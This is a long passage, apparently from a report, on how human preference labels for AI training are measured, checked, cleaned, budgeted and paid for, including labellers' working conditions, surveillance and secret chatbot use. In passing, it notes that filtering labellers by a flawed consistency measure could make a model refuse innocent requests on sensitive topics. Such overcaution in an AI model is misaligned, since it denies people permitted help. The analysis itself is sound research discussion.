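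Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

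A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair is open to dispute. On average, people rated its first version 15 points more harmful than the second, perhaps because maximising power sounds more like an engineer's ordinary goal. Without that pair, the share of large differences falls to 13%, so the effect doesn't depend on it. But two pairs are a narrow basis for a general estimate.

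A project can learn more by measuring both how consistent each labeller is and how often labellers agree with each other on the same comparisons. If everyone had the same leanings on each item, two people would agree as often as one person repeats their own choice. Suppose labellers repeat their choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 73% of the time. The 17-point gap reflects lasting differences between people. They may differ in taste, or they may interpret the instructions differently, with one person always reading "helpful" as informative and another as comforting. Repeating questions can't reveal such a misunderstanding, because each person answers consistently.

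If labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and repeated their own choices at the same rate, there would be no sign of lasting differences between them. This is a realistic possibility. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, less often than different InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other. The two studies used different comparisons, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but they show that disagreement between people needn't mean they have different values.

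### Removing inconsistent labellers

In Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, removing inconsistent labellers reversed 11.3% of the harm verdicts, which is lower than the published 18.6%. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five of the PluriHarms raters and recorded whether most of them scored it as harmful, using 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to combine the two counts.

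Li and colleagues also deliberately chose divisive prompts. They generated versions of each request at 11 levels of harm and took 64% of the final set from the middle three levels. A small shift in scores can easily reverse a majority on such prompts, so the rate would probably be lower on a more typical dataset.

A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency can make attentive labellers look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from locking one's own phone to secretly tracking a former partner. Someone who notices the differences and scores them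 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100 will look less consistent than someone who gives all five about 95.

This could help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The gap may also arise because people who condemn whole topics score as more consistent. If so, filtering on this measure would make a model more likely to refuse innocent requests on sensitive subjects.

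Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting more labels won't average out inconsistent answers, because the errors tend to go in one direction, though that finding depends on their measure. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They found no separate group of bad labellers. Inconsistency varied gradually across the pool, and age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted it. This weakens the case for filtering out inconsistent labellers, since a project would have to draw an arbitrary line and remove many ordinary people. An unstable choice can still carry information. Someone who picks the same answer three times out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable.

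They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency produces a better reward model. There is some reason to doubt it, because Stiennon and colleagues found that it didn't help to leave out labellers who agreed with them less.

To measure labellers' consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats are too few to rank individual labellers, because the measured rate for someone who is consistent 80% of the time would typically vary by 9 percentage points. But 40 labellers would supply 800 repeats between them, enough to estimate the pool's consistency to within about three points.

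## Checking and improving labels during the work

Agreement rates reveal a problem only after people have done the work. While labelling is under way, teams also need checks that catch poor labels before a model is trained on them, and they have to decide what to do with doubtful labels.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose answer the project has fixed in advance. Labellers see it among their ordinary work and shouldn't be able to tell it apart. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes how the company built such questions for OpenAI's 2019 project, in which labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text.

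OpenAI's model learned from the labels as they arrived, so the project needed about 5,000 an hour, each within 30 minutes. Scale AI normally had several people do or review each task, and held back finished batches until it knew more about the labellers. It had no time to do either on this project, so it sent each label to OpenAI after one person had made a choice.

Scale AI's staff usually wrote gold questions by hand, but that was hard here because few people could say with certainty which of four continuations was the most descriptive. Instead, the company gave a small share of each new project's tasks to several of its most trusted labellers. If nearly all of them chose the same continuation, the task became a gold question. Other labellers could join once there were enough gold questions, and Scale AI returned no work from people who scored below its threshold on these questions.

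Scale AI's system at first sent every labeller gold questions at the same fixed rate, so it was slow to detect when a good labeller had a bad day. The company then changed it to send more gold questions as soon as a labeller's quality seemed to dip. If the system needs 20 gold answers to assess a labeller and 5% of tasks are gold, the labeller completes 380 ordinary tasks before the assessment is ready. If 25% are gold, the labeller completes only 60.

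Labellers who had to pick the most descriptive continuation found that they could pass the gold questions by always choosing the longest one, which was usually right. This was faster, so they earned more. Scale AI noticed that quality and time per task were both falling, so it added gold questions in which the longest continuation was wrong and gave them extra weight.

Choosing gold questions by consensus favours easy items. Scale AI accepted this because it wanted to exclude cheats and unqualified people while leaving room for differences of opinion. A good score therefore shows that a labeller is paying attention, but is weak evidence of their judgement on hard comparisons. The company also had staff audit labellers close to the cutoff, to see whether it was removing good ones or keeping bad ones. Every day, workers relabelled a sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labelled, and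 the system raised an alarm if the results were worse than expected.

OpenAI's researchers still found it difficult to keep quality high. They often noticed a drop only after a model had finished training, and an unreliable worker's labels could reach the reward model before the checks caught them. They decided to collect future data in batches, which leaves time to check each one. Even with batches, if trusted labellers share a shortcut, such as favouring summaries that copy the original, gold questions built from their consensus will reward it.

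### Shared items and feedback

Stiennon and colleagues worked in batches on the Reddit project that followed. They drew 10 to 20% of the questions from a shared pool with no fixed answers. They used agreement on these questions as a crude measure of each labeller's quality, and showed labellers the cases where they had disagreed with others. Labellers could discuss hard comparisons in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional one-to-one video calls about disagreements. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeller agreed with them.

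Discussing disagreements can reveal problems with the instructions. If two labellers disagree about a summary because one thinks it must mention the writer's age, the researchers can clarify the rule for everyone. If they had used a gold question instead, they would only have marked one of the labellers wrong.

Giving the same comparisons to several labellers reduces the number of different comparisons a project can label. Suppose 40 labellers each judge 1,000 comparisons, 150 of them shared, with five people judging each shared comparison. The 6,000 shared labels cover only 1,200 comparisons, so the project labels 35,200 different comparisons instead of 40,000, a 12% reduction. However, it can then check each labeller's judgements against those of four others on each of 150 comparisons.

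### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In the Safe RLHF project, an outside company managed the labellers, and its reviewers checked each finished batch. The researchers then examined at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they saw. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers didn't demand complete agreement because that would have been unrealistic and expensive, and might have pushed the labels towards their own biases.

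How well this rule works depends more on the number of labels in the sample than on the percentage. The table shows the probability that a batch passes.

| Share of the batch's labels that reviewers would accept | 20 labels checked, 18 must pass | 100 labels checked, 90 must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 85% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% | 0.6% |

Checking a tenth of the labels in each batch is much more reliable with batches of 1,000 labels than with batches of 200. With the smaller size, many poor batches would pass the check.

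The labellers agreed with each other less than 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% standard. If each labeller had matched the researchers' choice on 90% of items, any two labellers would have matched each other on at least 80%. The figures may cover different items, but the researchers probably accepted any label they found reasonable, even if they would have chosen differently. Reviewers may also be inclined to accept a label if they see it before making their own choice.

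In a stricter check, reviewers would judge the items without seeing the labels, but the pass mark would have to be lower. Researchers on the Reddit project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a 90% standard would have rejected almost every batch. A project can set a sensible pass mark by first measuring how often its reviewers agree with each other.

### Watching for drift

Labellers' standards may change gradually as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches comparisons between a summary written by a person and one from a model trained only on demonstrations. A change in how often labellers preferred the model's summary could mean that their standards had changed, but it could also come from the model, which the researchers replaced with newer versions during the project. The rate stayed roughly constant, but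 a project that copies this check should keep one version of the model throughout. Using new posts each time, rather than repeating items, prevents labellers from relying on their memory of earlier answers.

Slow changes are hard to detect in small samples. If labellers prefer the model's summary 40% of the time and each batch contains 200 comparisons, the rates in two batches will typically differ by about five percentage points by chance. Only a change of about ten points or more would stand out. With 1,000 comparisons per batch, a change of four or five points would be noticeable.

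The overall rate can also stay steady because changes among labellers cancel out, for instance if half become stricter about length and half more lenient. The project should look at each labeller's rate, and examine long-serving and new labellers separately.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the labellers' accuracy and the right answers together, using only the pattern of the labellers' agreements, so it needs no gold questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data.

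The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's choices, and works out how accurate each labeller would be if that guess were correct. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to labellers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

In this example, Ana, Ben and Cara each judge the same 100 pairs of answers.

| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final |
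|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Cara | 30 | 95% | 96% |
| Ben | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Ana | 12 | 66% | 40% |

Compared with the majority's choices, Ana is right on 88% of pairs, Ben on 86% and Cara on 70%. After many rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. On the 12 pairs where Ana stands alone, there are two possibilities:

Ben and Cara are right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048

Ana is right: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072

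Ana is therefore right with probability 0.072 / (0.048 + 0.072), or 60%, so the method selects her answer over the majority's. If the estimates are correct, the method raises the accuracy of the final answers only from 88% to 90%. In this small example, it always selects Ana's answer.

The example assumes that both answers are equally likely to be better and that each labeller has a single accuracy. The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible right answer, so it can detect somebody who marks ties to avoid difficult choices, but it needs a lot of data per person. In the MultiPref dataset, with 227 labellers, Huang and colleagues found that most people with very low accuracy scores had labelled very few items, so a project shouldn't dismiss anyone on such a score.

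The researchers used the estimated answers to train models, and gave pairs more weight when reliable labellers agreed about them. A unanimous pair counted about 1.7 times as much as one that equally reliable labellers split three to two. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters won 46.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 after this training, compared with 43.7% after ordinary DPO. Most of the other combinations of model, dataset and training method also improved, though a few scores fell.

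Identifying reliable labellers may not explain all of the improvement. The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't record who gave each label, so the researchers treated the labels in each list position as if they came from one person. Models trained on this data still mostly improved. The method classed 32% of HelpSteer2's pairs as ties, compared with 12% for simple averaging, and the researchers removed ties before training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping disputed pairs.

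### Why the method fails for matters of taste

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that each comparison has a right answer. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer on every pair, but the calculation still treats people who often disagree with the majority as inaccurate.

In the example of the frog story for children, ten labellers split six to four. If the same six choose the better writing every time and the same four choose the gentler ending, the method will estimate that the six are almost always right and the four almost always wrong. It will then count each vote for the gentler story as further evidence for the other one, because a person who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. The method therefore turns a steady six-to-four difference in taste into near certainty about which story is better.

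That may be acceptable if labellers are applying the designers' judgement and the designers agree with the six, but not if the project wants to know what parents think. Coyne observes that projects differ strikingly over whether to remove people who give unexpected answers and whether to average out disagreement, and that in print they often give only partial reasons or none.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring reliability by how consistent each labeller's own judgements are. They would use repeated and reworded items to estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from inconsistency and how much from stable differences between people. The reward model would then give less weight to inconsistent labellers but full weight to someone who consistently holds a minority view. This suits matters of taste better than measuring agreement between labellers, but it depends on a good measure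 of consistency, and the one they used on harm ratings can penalise people for noticing real differences between prompts.

### Paying for care that nobody can see

An employer can't see how much care a labeller takes. Two papers from 2025 study this with an economic theory of contracts, in which an employer sets the terms of pay and a worker then chooses how hard to work. In the simplest version, the labeller judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of estimating η: having an expert judge some of the same items, and giving the labeller some items twice. In both cases,

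chance that the two labels match = (1 + cη) / 2

where c is between 0 and 1 and measures how informative each check is.

Checking labellers against an expert takes many items when careful people often disagree. Suppose that on every item, a careful labeller and the expert each have a 75% chance of choosing the more popular answer. A labeller who always takes care then matches the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who takes care on 80% of items and guesses on the rest matches 60% of the time. Telling these two apart, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 4,100 checks. Giving labellers the same items twice takes far fewer checks if careful people repeat their own choices 95% of the time. The two labellers would then repeat their choices 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated items would be enough to tell them apart.

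Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how clear-cut the comparisons are in four existing datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per person, which is too many to check weekly for someone who produces 1,000 labels a week. The researchers conclude that repeated items are usually better when preferences are ambiguous.

This depends on careful people being consistent. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. If they were all careful, c would be 0.36, and the same test would need about 1,900 repeats. The model also assumes that careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longest answer, as Scale AI's labellers learned to do, would be perfectly consistent and pass. A project that relies on repeats therefore still needs gold questions on which such shortcuts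 give the wrong answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then compare a fixed bonus for scoring above a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. For each, they measure how much worse off the employer is than if it could observe effort directly. They prove that, for a large number of checks n, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay. No contract can shrink it faster than 1/n. Going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the gap by about 58% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

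The bonus does worse because labellers adjust their effort to it. A labeller comfortably above the threshold can take a little less care with little risk of losing the bonus. To prevent this, the employer has to set the threshold close to the effort it wants, so some careful labellers miss the bonus through bad luck. Labellers who dislike risk want higher pay to make up for this. If labellers didn't mind risk, proportional pay would achieve the ideal with any number of checks.

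These proofs assume that the employer knows how much labellers dislike effort and risk, which real employers can only guess. The researchers tested the theory on existing data and in simulations, but didn't pay anyone under either contract.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use gold questions to decide which labellers get a bonus. They conclude that the answers should be certain, because otherwise a careful labeller may lose the bonus over a difference of opinion. The questions should also look like the ordinary work, or labellers will take care only when they recognise a test. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, because labellers can learn to spot a small set.

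Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to find suitable items, picking the comparisons on which it was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of the top tenth of comparisons by confidence. They suggest that experts review the selection. The experts should look for shortcuts in particular, since a reward model that favours long answers will be most confident where the longer answer won.

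The researchers tested these questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers nine times, and two of the nine items were gold questions. Half the people saw the gold questions as ordinary items with a clear answer, while the other half saw the same items with an added line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select. Everyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the basic payment.

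| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven items, both gold questions right | Accuracy, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Items with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful and careless people slightly better, as the theory predicts, but the two gaps differ by only four points, less than a third of one question out of seven. The line added to one attention check told people to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner, although the general instructions asked for the safer answer. Some people may have failed this check by following the general instructions.

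Both groups could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus makes people more careful. Testing that would require a group with the same average pay and no bonus.

### Whether removing weak data helps

Removing the doubtful labels that checks identify may not improve the model. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out low-confidence labels and weaker labellers, and report that this generally made the reward model less accurate.

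When a reward model is learning a small effect, such as how much a clear opening sentence matters, a label that is right with probability p adds to the signal roughly in proportion to 2p − 1. Random variation grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels.

| Labels used | Signal divided by variation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 labels, right 85% of the time | 22.1 |
| The same, plus 250 labels right 70% of the time | 22.6 |
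| The same, plus 250 labels right 60% of the time | 21.2 |

Weak labels help here if they are right at least about 67% of the time. Below that, the project should drop them or give them less weight.

In a broader test, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) applied 13 automatic cleaning methods to four preference datasets. Some methods used a language model or reward models to find pairs in which the rejected answer seemed better. Others used simple measures of prompt or answer quality. Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

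The most reliable method removed every pair for which more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher. It raised the score on all four datasets, including from 6.0 to 7.3 on Anthropic's data and from 6.5 to 6.8 on HelpSteer2. But across the 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of 52 cases.

Reversing suspicious labels lowered the score in 17 of 20 cases, while removing the pairs or prompts lowered it in 13 of 32. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the six reward models had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and reversing the label can't fix those pairs. In other cases, the models had flagged a label that was correct.

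Yeh and Li suggest removing 20 to 30% of the pairs, but the best share among those they tried ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on the dataset and method. On one dataset, removing the pairs with the smallest gap between the two answers' scores made results worse at every share tried. Using reward models both to clean the data and to judge the result is also somewhat circular, because the models may share biases such as favouring longer answers. Yeh and Li did compare GPT-4o's judgements with people's on 50 examples and found high agreement.

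These results are compatible with those of Stiennon and colleagues, whose Reddit project had trained its labellers and chosen suitable posts, so it had fewer hopeless items to remove. It also filtered by confidence and by labeller, whereas the best method in the later study examined each pair. In a test closer to the Reddit one, Huang and colleagues removed the MultiPref pairs that labellers had been least confident about. The Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, but the win rate on another test fell from 39.5% to 38.7%.

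Another option is to keep the data and use a training method that tolerates errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared the usual reward model, which learns from the gap between two answers' scores, with classifiers, using simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. The usual reward model did better at error rates below 10%, but the classifiers lost less accuracy as errors increased. The simulation made mistakes more likely on close comparisons, but it didn't include biases that people share. If most labellers prefer a confident false answer, a classifier will learn that preference too.

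A project can test whether filtering helps by training one reward model on all its data and another on the filtered data. It should then test both models on carefully checked comparisons that were left out of training and haven't been filtered. If the test set is filtered too, the filter may seem to help only because it removed the hard comparisons from the test.

### One label on many items or several on fewer

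A budget of 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times, two of the options that *Clean or Annotate* (2021) sets up for comparison. Squaring the ratio in the last table gives a rough measure of how much a reward model can learn from n labelled items:

n(2p − 1)²

If single labels are right 83% of the time, as the earlier estimate for the Reddit project suggested, a majority vote of three labels is right about 92% of the time. Labelling 12,000 items once then scores about 5,200, and labelling 4,000 items three times scores about 2,800. Under this formula, single labels score higher at any accuracy if items cost nothing to prepare. Three labels per item become the better choice if preparing an item costs more than about twice as much as labelling it once, as could easily happen when a specialist writes each prompt.

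*Learning to summarize from human feedback* followed the same logic, usually collecting one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) offers newer evidence from three datasets of emotion labels. The researchers used some people's labels to predict how others would label the same item. The second extra label on an item improved the prediction only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. In all 15 simulated cases, spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The researchers warn that this isn't a universal rule. The datasets also cover emotions rather than preferences between answers.

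A project still needs several labels per item to measure agreement, apply the Dawid-Skene method, build gold questions by consensus and learn how opinion divides. They are also worth buying for the test set, where each error distorts the measurement of every model. A reasonable plan is to label most training comparisons once and spend the rest of the budget on a shared pool and a carefully labelled test set.

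The project must also choose which comparisons to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that picking pairs to which the current reward model gave similar scores worked better, as did spending more of the budget in early rounds of training. But the study used a simulated judge and assumed that every pair cost the same to label. People find close pairs harder. If labellers were right on 65% of hard pairs and 85% of easy ones, the formula would make an easy label worth more than five times as much as a hard one. Close pairs may still teach the reward model more, because it already predicts the easy ones well, so a project should try a small batch of each with its own labellers before committing the budget.

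## Pay, working conditions, careless work and AI use

Gold questions and other checks catch poor labels, but the terms of the job affect how many poor labels workers produce. The simplest example is pay per task, under which faster workers earn more per hour. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) expected a summary to take about four minutes and offered Mechanical Turk workers $1 for it, or $15 an hour. A worker who had a chatbot write it in one minute could earn $60 an hour.

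Hourly pay, as in the Reddit summary project, removes the temptation to rush, but vendors often add a time limit and software that records labellers' hours. If labellers can lose the job for exceeding the limit, they have a reason to rush again.

### Deadlines, cancellations and unpaid time

Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, its requirements grew while its time limits and pay shrank. One retail expert first had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. Katya, whose first project had ended within days, later joined an almost identical one that also required her to make the model fail. She had the same amount of time and earned $8 an hour less.

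A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris worried about losing the job for being slow. Chris turned off the time-tracking software, Insightful, while reading instructions. After reaching a task's time limit, Chris stopped the timer and kept working without pay.

Suppose a task pays $45 an hour and has a limit of three and a half hours, but takes five. A labeller who hides the extra time earns $157.50, or $31.50 per hour worked. The manager sees a task that fits its limit, so has no reason to extend the limit and may shorten it. Labellers who record their time honestly then look slow. If people read instructions in unpaid time, they also have a reason to skim them.

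Insightful can affect careful work more directly. If Chris didn't type for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. A labeller may stop typing for several minutes to compare two long answers or look up a medicine dose.

Work could also arrive in bursts. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped what they were doing and raced to complete as many as they could before the tasks ran out, so the fastest people got the most work. Another worker recalled spending 16 hours a day for several days writing documents for an invented business.

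In late 2025, Wilkins reported in Futurism that Mercor was ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower pay rates. One cancelled project, Musen, had employed about 5,000 people. Mercor said the replacement project offered a steadier supply of tasks and let people work more hours a week.

Workers in poorer countries describe similar problems. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that some workers in Venezuela and Colombia had timers that left no time for toilet breaks. If they ran out of time, the task went back into the pool for someone else. Many platforms require unpaid training before the first paid task, and workers complained of long tests and conflicting instructions. Former Scale AI employees said the company set pay partly by how many labellers were available and how quickly it needed the data. When its subsidiary Remotasks left Kenya, some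 workers said it still owed them wages.

Google's raters complained about deadlines as early as 2023, when they were checking answers from its Bard chatbot. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg report in which six contract workers said they had to assess answers on subjects from medicine doses to state laws without specific expertise. Documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some earned as little as $14 an hour.

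Three minutes is very little time for this work. In OpenAI's book project, labellers took about two and a half minutes to read 600 tokens. At that speed, reading a short question and two answers of about 250 words each would take the whole three minutes, leaving no time to look up a dose.

### What surveys of labellers found

The InstructGPT labellers were much happier. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two neither agreed nor disagreed. All 19 were glad they had done the work, although six found it repetitive. They also appreciated the researchers' help and frequent communication.

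Labellers who disliked the job may have been less likely to reply. If none of those who didn't reply considered their pay fair, the share of all labellers who considered it fair would be a little over 40%. The organisation paying the labellers also sent the survey, which might discourage complaints even when answers are anonymous.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, an American union, and the campaign group TechEquity, is much bleaker. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight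 unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

More than half of the surveyed workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training.

The union campaigns for these workers, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey like this. Fortune (2025) reports that Levario, who led tasks for a team rating Google's AI at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, passed colleagues a union questionnaire about their pay and benefits. If the 160 respondents came through similar channels, people already in touch with the union would be overrepresented. Levario said GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after the questionnaire circulated, and a labour complaint accused the company of illegally silencing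 workers over pay.

Later in 2025, Goreja summarised a WIRED report that more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, most of them at GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs without warning. Many believed this was because they had raised concerns about pay and conditions. This is an allegation, but workers who believe it may hesitate to report that a deadline is too short.

The two surveys don't contradict each other. InstructGPT's labellers belonged to a small group that could ask the researchers questions, while the union surveyed people who worked through chains of contractors. The results suggest that conditions vary widely between projects, but neither survey can show how common good or bad conditions are.

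The evidence linking these conditions to the quality of preference data is testimony. The union's report states that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems, but its survey measured workers' opinions, not the accuracy of their labels. Journalists' interviews show how people respond to pressure but do not compare their work under different pay and conditions.

A project could test this by randomly giving some of its labellers five minutes per comparison and others ten, using comparisons with known errors. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 80% would take about 1,400 labels in each group. A similar test could compare two rates of pay.

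### Advertised pay in late 2026

Pay in 2026 varies greatly, even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table gives the highest and lowest median rates among the vendors the rate card compared over the preceding four weeks.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Vendors compared |
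|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the gap arises because vendors recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to people in the United States, the best-paying vendor typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Some individual advertisements offer even more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

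Generalists earn much less. Median pay for roles in English, including specialist ones, ranged from $12 to $160 an hour across vendors. The low end is close to the $15 median in the union's survey.

An advertised rate doesn't show what people take home, because they may get only a few hours of work. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or about an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, the median rate advertised in the United States for mathematics and science roles.

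### Monitoring software

Vendors told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, which in this industry mainly means using AI. The software can collect a lot of information about workers. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, more than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and must pass an invasive biometric check before earning money.

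Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises Reuters' account of the complaints, which allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and a video of their face, and Noyb objects that Scale AI repeated these checks without explanation.

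Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). By early November no regulator had found that the company broke the law. But agreement may mean little when contributors can't get paid work without giving it.

Even very detailed monitoring is a limited check on quality. A recording can show that a labeller pasted in an answer or chose between two long essays after four seconds, but not what they were thinking during a pause or whether they had a chatbot open on their phone.

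### How often labellers use AI

When labellers secretly use a chatbot to answer, the developer pays human wages for the chatbot's judgement. Many developers use AI feedback openly, but they know which model supplied it and can check it against human judgements. That check is of little use if the human labellers are also using AI. Vendors and journalists also cite the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on text generated by other models.

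Veselovsky and colleagues made an early estimate of how common AI use is among workers. In June 2023, 44 workers wrote 46 distinct summaries of medical paper abstracts, each about 100 words long. Nobody had told them whether they could use AI.

Commercial detectors at the time did badly on such text. GPTZero, one of the best known, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back for testing, and 97% when the test summaries came from abstracts that weren't used in training.

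The detector classed 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 46%, as AI-written. When the researchers required it to be 98% certain, the count fell to 15, or 33%. With so few summaries, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded workers' keystrokes. Workers pasted text into 41 of the summaries, though many only copied phrases from the abstract. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little with the original, the detector classed ten as AI-written. It classed all five of the fully typed summaries as human. Five cases offer only limited reassurance, because a detector that misclassified 45% of human-written summaries would still get all five right about one time in 20.

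A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used AI on a summarising task when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved this share. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other. Workers asked to avoid AI left out more of the essential keywords. A ban may therefore make each answer slightly worse but preserve the variety that a project pays people to provide.

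Both studies date from 2023 and used summarising tasks, which chatbots do easily. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but vendors now forbid their use, monitor workers and dismiss those they catch. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a vendor's project in 2026.

### Dismissals for using AI

People who train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Cox kept all three anonymous because their contracts forbid them to speak to the press. Their accounts don't include a dismissal rate.

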